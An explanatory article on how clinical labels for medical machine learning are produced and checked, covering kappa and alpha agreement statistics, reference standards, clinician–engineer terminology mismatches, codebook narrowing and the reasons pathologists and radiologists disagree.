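# Inconsistent clinical labels and re-labelling in machine learning when experts do not share terms

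## What a clinical label is and how agreement is measured

A clinical label is a category or value that a person attaches to a piece of patient data, such as "pneumonia" on a chest X-ray report, "ready for discharge" on an hour of intensive-care readings, or the type and size of a tumour on a scan. Many medical machine-learning models learn from records that experts have already labelled, so developers need labels in large numbers. Attaching labels is called annotation, and the person who does it is an annotator. When annotators, or the clinicians and engineers on one team, mean different things by the same label, teams go back over their data and change, merge or split labels, sometimes more than once. Each round is called a re-labelling pass, and it can introduce new inconsistencies while removing old ones.

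The usual method is supervised learning. A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. During training, a computer feeds it one record after another, compares its output with the expert's label, and adjusts the numbers to bring the output closer to the label. After enough rounds, the model produces plausible labels for records that no expert has seen. Developers then test it on records they held back and count how often its output matches the labels there. The labels are therefore used both to train the model and to judge it, and no step in the process checks them against the patient.

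Some targets, such as whether a patient died or how long they stayed, need no annotator because the hospital's system already records them. Annotation is for questions that require clinical judgement, and it is slow. Wac, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Requirements for a Data Annotation Tool for Intensive Care* that a single label can require a clinician to look at several measurements, the patient's history and the laboratory results.

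### One record, from the ward to the test set

A hypothetical patient in intensive care has a fever. A radiologist dictates a short report on the chest X-ray, describing a new hazy patch at the base of the left lung that could be infection or collapsed tissue. The hospital wants a model that picks out X-ray reports with signs of pneumonia, and this report will become one of its examples.

The engineers first extract the text and remove the patient's name. They also decide what other information annotators will see. An annotator who sees only the radiologist's text may well answer differently from one who also sees the temperature chart.

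The codebook is the written list of labels, with the definitions, rules and examples that annotators follow. Here it might contain two labels, "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", a definition of each, and a rule for hedged wording such as "possibly infection". For this patient the hedging rule matters more than either definition, because without it each annotator has to decide alone how to label such wording, and nobody can see afterwards how they decided.

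Wac and colleagues watched seven intensive-care clinicians label patient data with pens on printed sheets. Each clinician received the same five hospital stays, laid out as tables of hourly readings, and marked the periods in which staff were weaning the patient off a mechanical ventilator. They studied the readings, drew a mark, reread the readings with the mark in place, and often moved it. Some looked for the end of weaning first and others for the start. Some wrote their reasons on the sheet ("delivered oxygen reduced"), which a label alone would not record. The study had one observer, one 45-minute session and six junior doctors among its seven participants, so it is evidence about how clinicians go about the task but not about how often they agree.

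One opinion per record is rarely enough for a label that others will rely on, so teams collect several and reconcile them. In *Large language models for pneumonia detection in radiology reports via text analysis* (2026), intensive-care clinicians and doctoral candidates each labelled randomly assigned reports against preset criteria, without talking to one another. The team then reshuffled the reports so that a different expert read each one. Where the two readings differed, experts from different disciplines went through the report together and agreed on a final label. This review of disputed labels is called adjudication. Some teams also try to prevent disputes. For *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* (2026), ten readers attended a session to align on the working definition of each finding before they read the images independently.

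Finally, the engineers put the labelled report into either the training set or the test set. The British government's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development guiding principles* recommend that developers keep the two sets independent, and name the patient, the way staff acquired the data and the hospital site as things that can link them. If one X-ray of a person is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model can score well by picking up on that person's anatomy. Even if no patient appears in both sets, when one panel labels both with the same codebook, any peculiar reading of "pneumonia" will affect both, and the test cannot expose it.

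### Where the reference standard comes from

The reference standard, which many engineers call the ground truth, is the set of labels that developers treat as correct when they test a model. For some conditions, a laboratory result or a tissue sample can supply these labels. For many others, no such test exists, or doctors perform it only on some patients.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* (2026) used both kinds of truth in one dataset. It relied on tissue results for breast lesions that had been biopsied, and on image review by two senior ultrasound physicians for the rest. Doctors had mostly biopsied lesions that looked suspicious, so the kind of truth behind a label depended on how worrying the lesion had seemed. Tissue is even scarcer in eye cancer. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection and Risk Stratification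 of Choroidal Melanoma* (2025), most studies relied on expert assessment or on watching a lesion over time. One group counted a lesion as transformed if it grew by more than 0.5 mm within 24 months, so a different cut-off would have produced different labels from the same eyes.

Psychiatry is the extreme case because diagnosis rests on what patients report and what doctors observe. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* (2009), a review of psychiatric classification, states that the field lacks independent, objective criteria for sorting disorders. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) established the correct answers for nine written cases mainly through expert consensus and had senior psychiatrists review the answers. They described them as points of comparison, not a definitive ground truth.

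*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined the evidence behind eye-image software that regulators had approved in Europe, Australia or the United States. Of 167 datasets used to measure the software's diagnostic accuracy, 17% took their labels from one grader, 26% from two and 25% from three or more. For nearly a third, the studies did not report the number of graders. Methods for settling disagreements between graders ranged from majority vote to a senior clinician's decision.

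Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that every ground truth in machine learning results from choices about whom to observe and when, which features to record, who writes the list of labels and who applies them. Other choices would have given a different ground truth for the same task. In their medical example, experienced neurologists spent hours painting regions onto images of brain slices by hand, and the developers then treated the painted images as the true values. In another example, a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types reached 74% accuracy. When the researchers grouped the same pixels into 5 broader classes, a new model reached 92%. Neither list of classes is wrong, and which one to use depends on whether the people who choose a landing site need the finer distinctions.

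Högberg and colleagues also argue against treating the expert as an oracle who is always right, or as a neutral sensor who registers what is there, because radiologists differ from one another and the same radiologist can read the same image differently on a second occasion. They add that more data would not help, since someone has to choose and label that data too. These arguments are persuasive, but a label can be constructed without being arbitrary. A biopsy leaves much less room for choice than the opinion of two physicians, even though people still decide whom to biopsy and how to read the slide. The most useful advice in the paper is to build more than one reference standard for the same problem and see how much a model's results change, which Högberg and colleagues admit costs more.

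### Two ways to disagree

Clinicians can disagree about what a label means. For example, the medical literature contains several conflicting definitions of "weaning". One clinician might count it from the first reduction in the ventilator's support, another only from the patient's first attempt to breathe without it. Both would read the chart correctly but mark different hours as weaning. Wac and colleagues removed this source of disagreement by defining weaning in the instructions as reducing the machine's support with the aim of taking out the breathing tube.

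Clinicians can also share a definition and apply it differently. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) examines labels from 11 consultants at one Glasgow hospital, who each independently graded the same 60 patient records on the same five-point scale, from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each record held only six values: two drug doses, the oxygen supplied, the oxygen in the blood, blood pressure and heart rate. The consultants' grades still differed, and the researchers attributed this mainly to bias, judgement and unwanted variability between people.

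Differences in definition and differences in judgement are not always easy to tell apart. The phrase "relatively stable" is vague, so two consultants who accept it may still apply different thresholds. The distinction matters in practice because a clearer codebook can resolve a clash of definitions but may do little for a difference in judgement.

### Counting agreement

Agreement is how often annotators give the same label to the same item, and it is often low among clinicians. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the number of items with matching labels divided by the total number of items.

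Percent agreement can flatter. Two annotators who answer "no pneumonia" to nearly everything will match most of the time even if neither reads a word. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now called Cohen's kappa, for two annotators who label the same items:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of items on which two annotators would be expected to match if each used every label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. It is the sum, over all labels, of the share of items the first annotator gave that label multiplied by the share the second annotator gave it. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

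Suppose two clinicians label 100 notes for pneumonia and agree on 90. The table shows the agreement calculation for two such sets of notes, one in which pneumonia is rare and one in which it is common.

| | Pneumonia rare | Pneumonia common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say pneumonia | 5 | 45 |
| Both say no pneumonia | 85 | 45 |
| Only the first clinician says pneumonia | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second clinician says pneumonia | 5 | 5 |
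| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The clinicians disagree on 10 of the 100 notes in each set, so observed agreement is 0.90 both times. In the rare set, each clinician labels 10 notes "pneumonia" and 90 "no pneumonia". Chance agreement is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. In the common set, each labels 50 notes "pneumonia", so chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Kappa differs only because the share of notes labelled "pneumonia" differs between the sets.

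Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, found the same effect in real veterinary data. Two examiners graded the left eyes of 60 dogs to advise on breeding. They agreed on 53, but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of those 53 were "yes". When the researchers changed the agreed cases to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" and kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Kappa can even be negative. If two clinicians agree that 90 notes are negative and each flags 5 notes as positive that the other does not, kappa is about −0.05.

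Statisticians often call this a paradox and have proposed alternative measures. One, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, is twice the observed agreement minus 1, which gives 0.80 for both sets of notes. Kowalska and colleagues report the objection that it describes an idealised, balanced population that no clinic has. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives about 0.88 for the rare set.

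The low figure may not need correcting. In the rare set, at least one clinician said "pneumonia" for 15 notes, and they agreed on 5 of them. In the common set, they agreed on 45 out of 55. The common set therefore has much better labels for a developer who wants a model to find pneumonia, but the 90% agreement figure does not show this. It makes sense to report agreement for each label separately. Kowalska and colleagues define agreement on "yes" as twice the number of joint "yes" labels, divided by that doubled number plus the number of disagreements. Agreement on "no" is calculated the same way. In the rare set, this gives 0.50 for "pneumonia" and 0.94 for "no pneumonia". For the dogs' left eyes, it was 94% for "yes" and only 22% for "no".

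Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more. For each item, one computes the share of all annotator pairs whose labels match. For example, if three of four clinicians say "pneumonia", three of the six pairs match, which gives 0.5. The average over all items is the observed agreement. To get chance agreement, one squares each label's overall share and adds the results. Cohen's formula then gives kappa from these two values. Every item must have the same number of labels. With many categories, a single overall score can hide a category on which annotators agree poorly, so *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2025) advises checking each category's contribution.

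Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics for language data, lists alpha's advantages: it accepts any number of annotators, allows missing labels, and can count a disagreement between nearby points on an ordered scale as smaller than one between distant points. On a scale like the Glasgow one, a disagreement between A and B can therefore count less than one between A and E.

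Boberg and colleagues needed alpha because 1,038 doctors in 19 countries each received only two of the study's nine cases. Two doctors who read the same case gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Disagreement was therefore about 45%, compared with about 87% expected by chance, and 1 − 45/87 gives the published alpha of 0.48.

### Reading a low kappa

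Whether 0.48 counts as poor agreement depends on the scale. Klaus Krippendorff's convention, which Boberg and colleagues follow, treats anything below 0.67 as poor, while the field trials for the fifth edition of the DSM, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, called kappas between 0.40 and 0.59 "good". The adjectives can differ even within one paper. Sylolypavan and colleagues, comparing the outputs of models trained on the consultants' labels, describe a Cohen's kappa of 0.255 as "minimal" and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.236 as "fair". The number is more useful than the adjective if it is reported with the percent agreement, the share of each label and a confidence interval. For the dogs' left eyes, the interval ran from −0.02 to 0.38, so the data could not rule out agreement at chance level.

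A low kappa shows that the label on a record depends a good deal on who annotated it, at least for those annotators, that codebook and that mix of patients. It does not show who is right, since, as Kowalska and colleagues note, one or both examiners may be wrong. A high kappa does not prove the labels correct either, because two examiners can misread the same guideline in the same way. James adds that oversimplified instructions can raise agreement, and that low agreement may come from ambiguous records.

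Kappa also cannot distinguish between annotators who define a label differently and annotators who share a definition but judge cases differently. If one clinician always labels "possibly infection" as pneumonia and another does so only when the wording seems strong enough, their pattern of agreement may be the same as that of two clinicians who share a rule but apply it inconsistently. To find out which has happened, someone has to go back to the disputed records and ask the annotators what they took the label to mean.

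## How clinicians and engineers come to read one label differently

Agreement statistics compare people who choose from the same list of labels. But a clinical machine-learning project may have two lists, because the clinicians and the engineers each sort the patient data for their own purposes. *Why Interdisciplinary Teams Fail* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happened on two projects and what trouble it caused.

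Both projects paired speech-language pathologists, who assess and treat speech and communication problems, with researchers who build language-processing software, to use AI in telehealth (care delivered remotely). Everyone belonged to an American academic institution, and the teams met over Zoom. Yao and colleagues interviewed a convenience sample of 13 people they could readily reach, six on the clinical side and seven on the technical side. Each interview lasted 35 to 60 minutes, and the interviewers encouraged people to share their screens and talk through examples of their own data. They asked clinicians how they record data and explain it to their partners, and technical experts what they took the clinical data to mean. Two researchers then independently coded, or labelled, the transcripts and settled their differences by discussion.

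Yao and colleagues organised the results using activity theory, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. It treats any piece of work as a person acting on an object with tools, within a community that has its own rules and division of labour. The approach suits this subject because it compares what each profession does with the same patient data. Its drawback is that the interviewers built their questions around a framework they valued for bringing out "contradictions and tensions", and they asked people about their difficulties, so they were always likely to hear about some.

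### Two taxonomies for the same session

After a remote session, a pathologist may have video, audio, a transcript of the patient's speech and a log of how the patient used the platform. To interpret these records, clinicians develop or adopt a taxonomy, a set of categories for symptoms, behaviours or responses. The taxonomy has to follow professional guidelines and stay the same from one appointment to the next, since clinicians will use its codes to plan treatment or diagnose a disorder. They enter the codes in a spreadsheet or the health record, check particular symptoms against video clips, and summarise the findings in a report.

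The engineers use that spreadsheet to make a second taxonomy of labels that a model can learn. They remove poor entries, split the data into training and test sets, and check that the mix of labels suits the kind of model they plan to use. Later they send the clinicians a performance report with figures such as accuracy, which many clinicians find hard to relate to patient care.

Clinicians and engineers may also be looking at different evidence. One AI expert described turning a session's audio into a machine-generated transcript and then into a structured data file. Another had gone back to the video and audio because the transcript lost passages where people talked over each other and did not reliably show who was speaking. A clinician said the subjective part of a session is hard to understand for anyone who was not there. An engineer who reads "frustrated" beside a line of transcript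 cannot check the label against the child's expression, which the pathologist saw.

Yao and colleagues describe how the engineers' data format may have no place for a category that matters in the clinic, and how a broad technical label may hide a fine clinical distinction. They do not follow a single label through the whole process, so an invented example may help.

A therapist watches a four-year-old and a parent over video to see how the parent helps the child to speak, which she calls prompting. In a direct prompt, the parent says the word and asks the child to repeat it. In an indirect prompt, the parent, for example, holds up a ball and waits. She separates the two because a child who finds the word after a pause needed less help. She also has a code for moments when the parent answers on the child's behalf, and she leaves a row blank when nothing of interest happens.

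The engineer thinks the task is to find the moments when a parent prompts the child. Thirty examples of parents answering for the child seem too few to learn from, and the engineer expects two large categories to be easier to train on than four uneven ones. The 400 spreadsheet rows change as follows.

| Therapist's code | Rows | Engineer's label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 180 | Prompt | The model cannot learn to tell it from an indirect prompt |
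| Indirect prompt | 120 | Prompt | The model cannot learn to tell it from a direct prompt |
| Parent answers for the child | 30 | Other | Mixed with moments when nothing happened |
| Blank | 70 | Other | The therapist has no category that matches "other" |

Each choice is defensible. A few months later, the engineer reports that the software finds prompts with 90% accuracy. The therapist is delighted because she wants to know which parents have learned to wait, but the software cannot identify them. Neither person has said anything false, and because both spreadsheets use the heading "prompt", neither has a reason to ask what the other means by it. They also interpret the blank rows differently. The engineer took them to mean that nothing had happened, but the therapist had also left rows blank when the sound cut out.

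Yao and colleagues point out that when clinicians and engineers unknowingly use the same phrase to mean different things, both groups believe they have understood, so the misunderstanding is hard to detect. They give "model" as an example. To an engineer, a model is a trained formula, while a speech therapist who models a word says it aloud for the child to copy. Another example is "validity", which clinicians usually use to mean that a test measures what it is supposed to measure, while engineers are more likely to think of checking a model on records that were not used to train it.

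Merging categories is often sensible, as it could be for the Mars terrain labels, but in the invented case it caused trouble because only one side knew about it. One technical participant in the study had a more cautious approach. When the team did not know whether a piece of information mattered to clinicians, they put it in a category called "other" and asked for advice instead of deleting it. This preserves the data, but if nobody asks, the model will learn "other" as if it were a real kind of behaviour.

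### Why a longer explanation may not help

Yao and colleagues report that asking someone what they meant can make confusion worse, because the explanation often contains more specialist words. People who have used a professional vocabulary with colleagues for years stop noticing that it is specialized.

Suppose the therapist asks what is in the "other" column, and the engineer replies that it is a residual class, pooled to reduce class imbalance. This means that some kinds of moment were too rare to learn from, so they were combined into one category. But the therapist now has two new terms to ask about, and the next answer may introduce a third. If she gives up here, she still does not know that the category includes her 30 cases of parents answering for their children. Yao and colleagues describe frustration on both sides in such exchanges, and sometimes open dispute. One clinician, recalling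 a misunderstanding, could say only that the cause was "probably the terminology that we didn't understand".

Putting the explanation into the listener's jargon is also a poor fix, because the person who made the original point may not know the terms needed to check the translation. Yao and colleagues therefore favour everyday language, along with concrete data that both sides can look at together (boundary objects) and team members who know both fields (knowledge brokers).

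One participant avoids all technical terms with clinicians, believing that clinicians do not need them and would find them overwhelming. This is considerate when discussing much of the engineering, but it is risky for labels because the clinician is best placed to notice that a category has changed. An engineer who does not explain which codes went into which class omits details that the clinician could have corrected.

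### What the interviews say about re-labelling

Yao and colleagues devote one short paragraph to re-labelling. They write that a clinician may spend a long time clarifying what an annotation means, while a technical expert may run into repeated obstacles when trying to re-label or merge categories. They report that participants noted that each pass over the data risks introducing new inconsistencies, particularly without a shared understanding of the terms. Yao and colleagues paraphrase this point without quoting any participants or saying how many made it.

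The researchers suggest that one misinterpreted label might cast doubt on the validity of all of a model's predictions. This is plausible, but they offer it as an illustration and did not observe it in either project.

Another interview comes closer to a first-hand account. An AI expert had worked through a set of transcripts and resolved the problems she found. A clinician then read the same transcripts by hand, looking for inconsistencies. The expert found that she was giving the clinician instructions that were perfectly clear to herself while "making assumptions that may not be the assumptions on her end". This shows how a second pass could add inconsistencies. The first annotator makes dozens of small decisions about awkward cases and leaves most of them unwritten. The second annotator knows the labels but not those decisions, and settles similar cases differently. Records that the second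 person has changed then follow one set of decisions, and the rest follow the other. In this instance, the two talked openly and went back to fix the problems.

The evidence has other weaknesses. Nobody counted labels, passes or changes, so the interviews cannot show how often re-labelling happened or whether it improved or worsened the data. Five of the 13 participants had less than a year's experience in their field, and only one had more than five. Yao and colleagues use the clinician's remark about terminology as evidence of a deep knowledge gap, yet the same clinician called the episode "a little miscommunication" and guessed that it was the only one of its kind. They also list one participant as a clinician but elsewhere describe the same person as an AI expert, and they attribute a quotation to participant 19 when there were only 13. They acknowledge that findings from small teams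 in one clinical field may not carry over to others. The double taxonomy is better supported than the claim about re-labelling because it rests on people's descriptions of their ordinary work. The re-labelling claim is best treated as a hypothesis from people who have done the job.

### A codebook that narrowed over three years

Two professions can also write a codebook together and end up with labels that neither had in mind at the start. *Constructing a Classification Scheme* (Valentine, Bohn and colleagues, 2024) reports on an ethnographic study that followed a group of medical and AI researchers for three years. The group wanted a computer vision system to interpret images or video in hospital intensive care. Their original plan, driven by clinical needs, was to classify complex clinical activities. By the end, the codebook had narrowed to identifying physical objects and simpler activities.

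Valentine and colleagues attribute the consequences to decisions the group made long before annotation began. The group had to settle which data it could collect, which activities anyone could detect in those data, which classes to offer, and what rules assigned items to classes. Annotators can only apply the labels they are given, so these decisions fixed much of what the model would learn.

A decision about data collection can limit which labels are possible. In an earlier intensive-care project, according to MIT Technology Review's *A new study shows what it might take to make AI useful*, the AI researchers talked to nurses and other hospital staff and concluded that depth sensors would protect people's privacy better than ordinary cameras. A depth sensor measures how far away things are, and the researchers had only silhouettes to work with. Clinicians took part in that choice, and the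 reason for it was good. But while an annotator can see from a silhouette that somebody is leaning over a bed, they can hardly see which drug the person is giving or whether the patient looks distressed. The choice of sensor therefore ruled out labels that depend on those details before anyone could propose them for the codebook.

The list narrows further to activities the software can be expected to detect. Stanford Medicine's *Intensive Care Unit Clinical Pathway Support* describes a project with depth sensors in eight intensive-care rooms, whose stated goal is to automatically list all the activities that take place in the unit over a day. The first stage covers a patient getting out of bed, a patient getting out of bed and walking, and a nurse cleaning a patient's mouth. The next adds activities such as X-rays, ultrasound scans and turning a patient over. Nearly all of these involve large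 movements or bulky equipment. Much of what a doctor does in intensive care, such as judging whether a patient is confused or deciding to reduce sedation, may appear in the sensor data as a person standing still.

Mouth care is useful to record but hard to identify by sight, because a nurse leaning over a patient's head could also be clearing the breathing tube or straightening a pillow. A team might tell annotators to label "mouth care" only when they can see a swab, but the nurse's hand usually hides it. The team can keep the clinical label and accept that annotators will guess, or replace it with "swab" and "person leaning over the patient's head", which most people will mark in the same way. The second choice increases agreement, but the records no longer show whether the patient received mouth care. Someone then has to write a rule to infer that from swabs and leaning. Writing this rule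 requires the clinical judgement that was left out of the codebook, and the person writing it may be an engineer.

A codebook can therefore drift even when nobody at the meeting misunderstands the labels. A clinician there may accept "person leaning over the patient's head" as the best that the sensors allow. But a new doctor on the ward, who was not at the meeting, may take the output for a record of care if the project still describes it that way.

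Some of the pressure on labels comes from outside both professions. Computer Vision News (2024) summarises an ethnographic study of medical imaging datasets that involved three health-technology organisations in Northern and Western Europe and interviews with 46 people, including medical professionals, data scientists, designers and managers. The researchers asked who decides what to label and which definitions to use. They found influences including regulation, the setting in which people create and use the data, and commercial and operational pressures. A label may therefore be narrow because of a deadline, and neither clinicians nor engineers would guess that from the codebook.

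A similar gap between clinicians and engineers can appear before any labels exist. *Sketching AI Concepts with Capabilities and Examples* (2024) describes workshops held to think up uses for AI in intensive care. The workshops produced many ideas that would be useful to clinicians, but it was unclear whether and how the team could build them with the intensive-care dataset it had. The team held a further workshop on 12 of the ideas and worked out what data each one required, how well a model would need to perform and what harm its errors could do. This let the team consider whether the ideas were feasible while it was still easy to change plans.

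Valentine and colleagues watched a group over three years, whereas Yao and colleagues relied on what people remembered in interviews of an hour or less. Observation is much better for studying drift, since people who have agreed to a series of small changes may not recall how much those changes add up to. But Valentine and colleagues studied only one collaboration, and some codebooks surely become richer over time.

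### Three British consortia

Henkin, Remfry and colleagues (2023) also interviewed 13 people for *Investigating Collaborative Data Practices*, which provides a check from a different setting. The interviewees came from three British research consortia, each with about 30 researchers, that apply AI to large sets of health records to study people with several long-term conditions. Six were data scientists, three were clinicians, and the others were an epidemiologist, a statistician and two coordinators of patient involvement.

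People adjusted what they told each other depending on how much they thought the listener knew. One data scientist leaves hyperparameters, the settings an engineer fixes before training, out of conversations with clinicians, saying "They just need some charts." When Henkin and colleagues asked what people wanted to know about someone else's model, data scientists mentioned the number of layers and the code. A clinician wanted to know what data had gone in, because that determines what comes out. A chart of results does not answer that question, which is the one most likely to uncover a merged or redefined category.

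One participant said that the language changes after about five years of working together. Before that, the participant said, the codes in the International Classification of Diseases, the standard list of diagnoses, had been "just numbers" to colleagues from other fields. Consortia of this kind typically have funding for three or four years, so some may end before their members learn each other's terms.

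The size of the consortium made the problem worse. The epidemiologist had already done "mapping" with colleagues and knew that other groups in the consortium were doing it too, but did not know what their work involved. In work with health records, mapping usually means translating one set of codes into another. If the epidemiologist meant this, two groups in one project were building separate translations of the same kind of data, and the difference in profession was not the only cause of the problem.

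Henkin and colleagues also report that health records are confidential and data providers decide who may see them, an obstacle that hardly features in the speech-therapy study. A data scientist explained that the time to spot odd entries is while the data are still dirty, which is exactly when the team may not show them to anyone outside a small authorised group. Some teams made up dummy data so that they could discuss the analysis with colleagues who had no access. Some providers would not allow screen sharing on a video call even between two people with permission to see the data, who then had to sit in the same room. An engineer may therefore have to decide alone whether to label a strange value a typing error or a rare illness, because the person qualified to decide never saw the record.

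None of the 13 described a dispute over a particular label or a re-labelling pass. This may be partly because the consortia were in their first full year and many had only just received their data. Their records also came with diagnostic codes assigned during ordinary care, so there was less annotation to argue about. The British interviews support the idea that clinicians and data scientists see the same data differently and, with the best intentions, hide details from each other. The speech-therapy study is still the main source for the claim that this leads to repeated and inconsistent re-labelling.

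Yao and colleagues also divide the professions too sharply. They write that clinicians with the same training can talk to one another "without ambiguity", and that confusion begins when an outsider joins. But one of their own participants, asked about sorting parents' behaviour during sessions, said that clinicians also found it hard to tell the types apart. The Glasgow consultants, all from one hospital, also disagreed with one another. The answer an engineer gets about what a label means may therefore depend on which clinician they ask.

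## Why clinicians disagree about the same label

The remedy for disagreement about a label depends on why clinicians disagree. Sylolypavan and colleagues name four main sources of inconsistent annotation: too little information (poor data or unclear guidelines), too little expertise, human error, and the subjectivity of the task. To tell whether a better codebook would help, a team needs to separate unclear guidelines from poor data, because it can rewrite guidelines quickly but may never recover missing data. It also needs to split subjectivity into how much evidence a clinician requires and what the clinician cares about.

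| Reason | What happens | How it shows up in the labels | Would a better definition help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The record lacks a fact that would settle the label, and each annotator fills the gap | Disputes gather on thin records and fall when annotators see more | Only by adding a rule for incomplete records |
| Unclear wording | Annotators understand the label, or the words in the record, in different senses | Disputes gather on particular words, and each person keeps taking the same side | Yes |
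| Differing thresholds | Annotators look for the same thing but need different amounts of it | Disputes fall between neighbouring categories, and some people are always stricter | Partly, if someone can put the threshold into words or numbers |
| Differing values | Annotators weigh two goals, or two kinds of mistake, differently | Disputes persist when everyone accepts the same facts | No |
| Slips | An annotator misreads, misclicks or judges differently on another day | Disputes are scattered, and people contradict their own earlier labels | No, but a second reading does |

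One dispute can have several of these causes. To tell them apart, a team can ask the annotators what they meant and also give the same person the same record twice. A clinician with a settled definition and threshold should give the same answer both times, whereas slips will change answers at random.

### From the X-ray to the word to the label

An annotator who labels chest X-ray reports has to interpret both the radiologist's words and the codebook's. According to Sylolypavan and colleagues, Xia and Yetisgen-Yildiz measured a Cohen's kappa of only 0.085 between clinical annotators who identified pneumonia from such reports, and concluded that "medical training alone is not sufficient for achieving high inter-annotator agreement". If the annotators would have agreed on half the reports by chance, this kappa would mean they agreed on about 54%. Pneumonia may have been rare in these reports,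 which would lower kappa, but a developer would still lack reliable examples of it.

Some of the disagreement comes from the vocabulary of radiology reports. "Consolidation" describes an area of lung whose air spaces have filled with something, such as fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia often causes it, but so do other conditions. "Infiltration", or "infiltrate", is vaguer. Some doctors use it for any hazy area, and others use it almost as a synonym for pneumonia. "Pneumonia" is an illness, which doctors normally diagnose from the fever, cough and blood results as well as the image. Radiologists choose among these words when writing for a colleague who knows the patient and can fill in the missing context, but an annotator who reads the report months later has only the text.

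The label "pneumonia" can mean at least three things: the radiologist named pneumonia, the radiologist described an appearance that would fit pneumonia, or the patient had pneumonia. The table shows how each meaning applies to some typical wordings.

| Wording in the report | Radiologist names pneumonia | Appearance would fit pneumonia | Patient has pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Consolidation at the left base" | No | Yes | Unknown |
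| "Left basal infiltrate" | Depends on how the annotator reads the word | Probably | Unknown |
| "Possible pneumonia or collapse" | Depends on the rule for hedged wording | Yes | Unknown |
| "Lungs clear" | No | No | Unlikely, but an early infection may not show |

Two annotators who give a label different meanings will disagree about the same report however carefully they read it. A written definition of the label resolves this disagreement, but annotators still cannot determine whether the patient was ill, because the report does not contain that information. A team that wants to know who was ill has to show annotators the patient's chart. Even then, clinicians may disagree about the definition of the illness, as they do for sepsis.

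Developers increasingly use software to turn radiology reports into labels. Flanders, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* that this used to require a custom-trained language program for each task, but that large language models can now produce standardised labels in bulk from the reports and a well-designed prompt. A model that always treats "infiltrate" as pneumonia will be more consistent than a group of doctors, but someone still has to decide whether "infiltrate" should be labelled that way. If the prompt does not specify this, the model will apply one unexamined answer to every report.

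### Where one category ends and the next begins

Pathologists disagree about breast biopsies even though they have established categories and look at the tissue itself. They sort biopsies into benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (cancerous cells still confined to the milk ducts) and invasive cancer. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), 115 pathologists from eight American states each read 60 slides. Of their 6,900 diagnoses, 75.3% matched those of a panel of three experts.

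| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists agreed | Chose something more severe | Chose something less severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | not possible |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | not possible | 4% |

Most of the disputes were between neighbouring categories. In 2,070 readings of slides that the panel called atypia, the pathologists called 719 benign and 353 DCIS, but only 8 invasive cancer. Elmore and colleagues describe a continuum of features, from benign to malignant, on which people impose boundaries. Atypia lies in the middle, with no sharp boundary on either side. The pathologists also had some sense of when a slide was near a boundary. They matched the panel on 81% of the slides they rated easier and 62% of those they rated harder.

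The 48% reflects more than differences in thresholds. Elmore and colleagues gave participants no standard definitions and asked them to read the slides as they would at work, so some may have used different criteria. Participants saw only one slide per case, whereas a hospital pathologist can request more slides and extra stains. Expertise had a modest effect. Pathologists who saw fewer than five breast cases a week matched the panel 72% of the time, compared with 80% for those who saw at least 20. The researchers also included far more atypia and DCIS than a clinic would see, so everyday agreement should be higher than 75.3%.

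The panel's three members also disagreed on 60 of the 240 slides when they worked alone, and they settled those by discussion. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's labels predict what happens to patients better than the participants' labels do.

Some clinicians are consistently stricter than others. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, nine breast pathologists independently graded more than 400 slides as low, intermediate or high grade. Some tended to give lower grades and others higher ones. Merging the low and intermediate grades reduced the variability only slightly.

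Clinicians also disagree about labels that have an exact numerical threshold. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists estimated what share of tumour cells carried the protein PD-L1 in 199 cases of lung cancer. All three agreed in 83 of 136 cases (61%) around the 1% cut-off and in 41 of 63 (65%) around the 50% cut-off. Even with exact cut-offs, each pathologist had to judge by eye whether a tumour was above or below them.

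Some of this variation comes from pathologists changing their own diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* summarises earlier research in which pathologists read the same biopsies twice, months apart. They repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of DCIS, but only 53% of atypia. The figure for atypia is hardly better than the 48% agreement between Elmore's pathologists and the panel, although the comparison is rough because the study designs differed. This suggests that a good part of the disagreement over atypia would remain even if everyone used the same definition.

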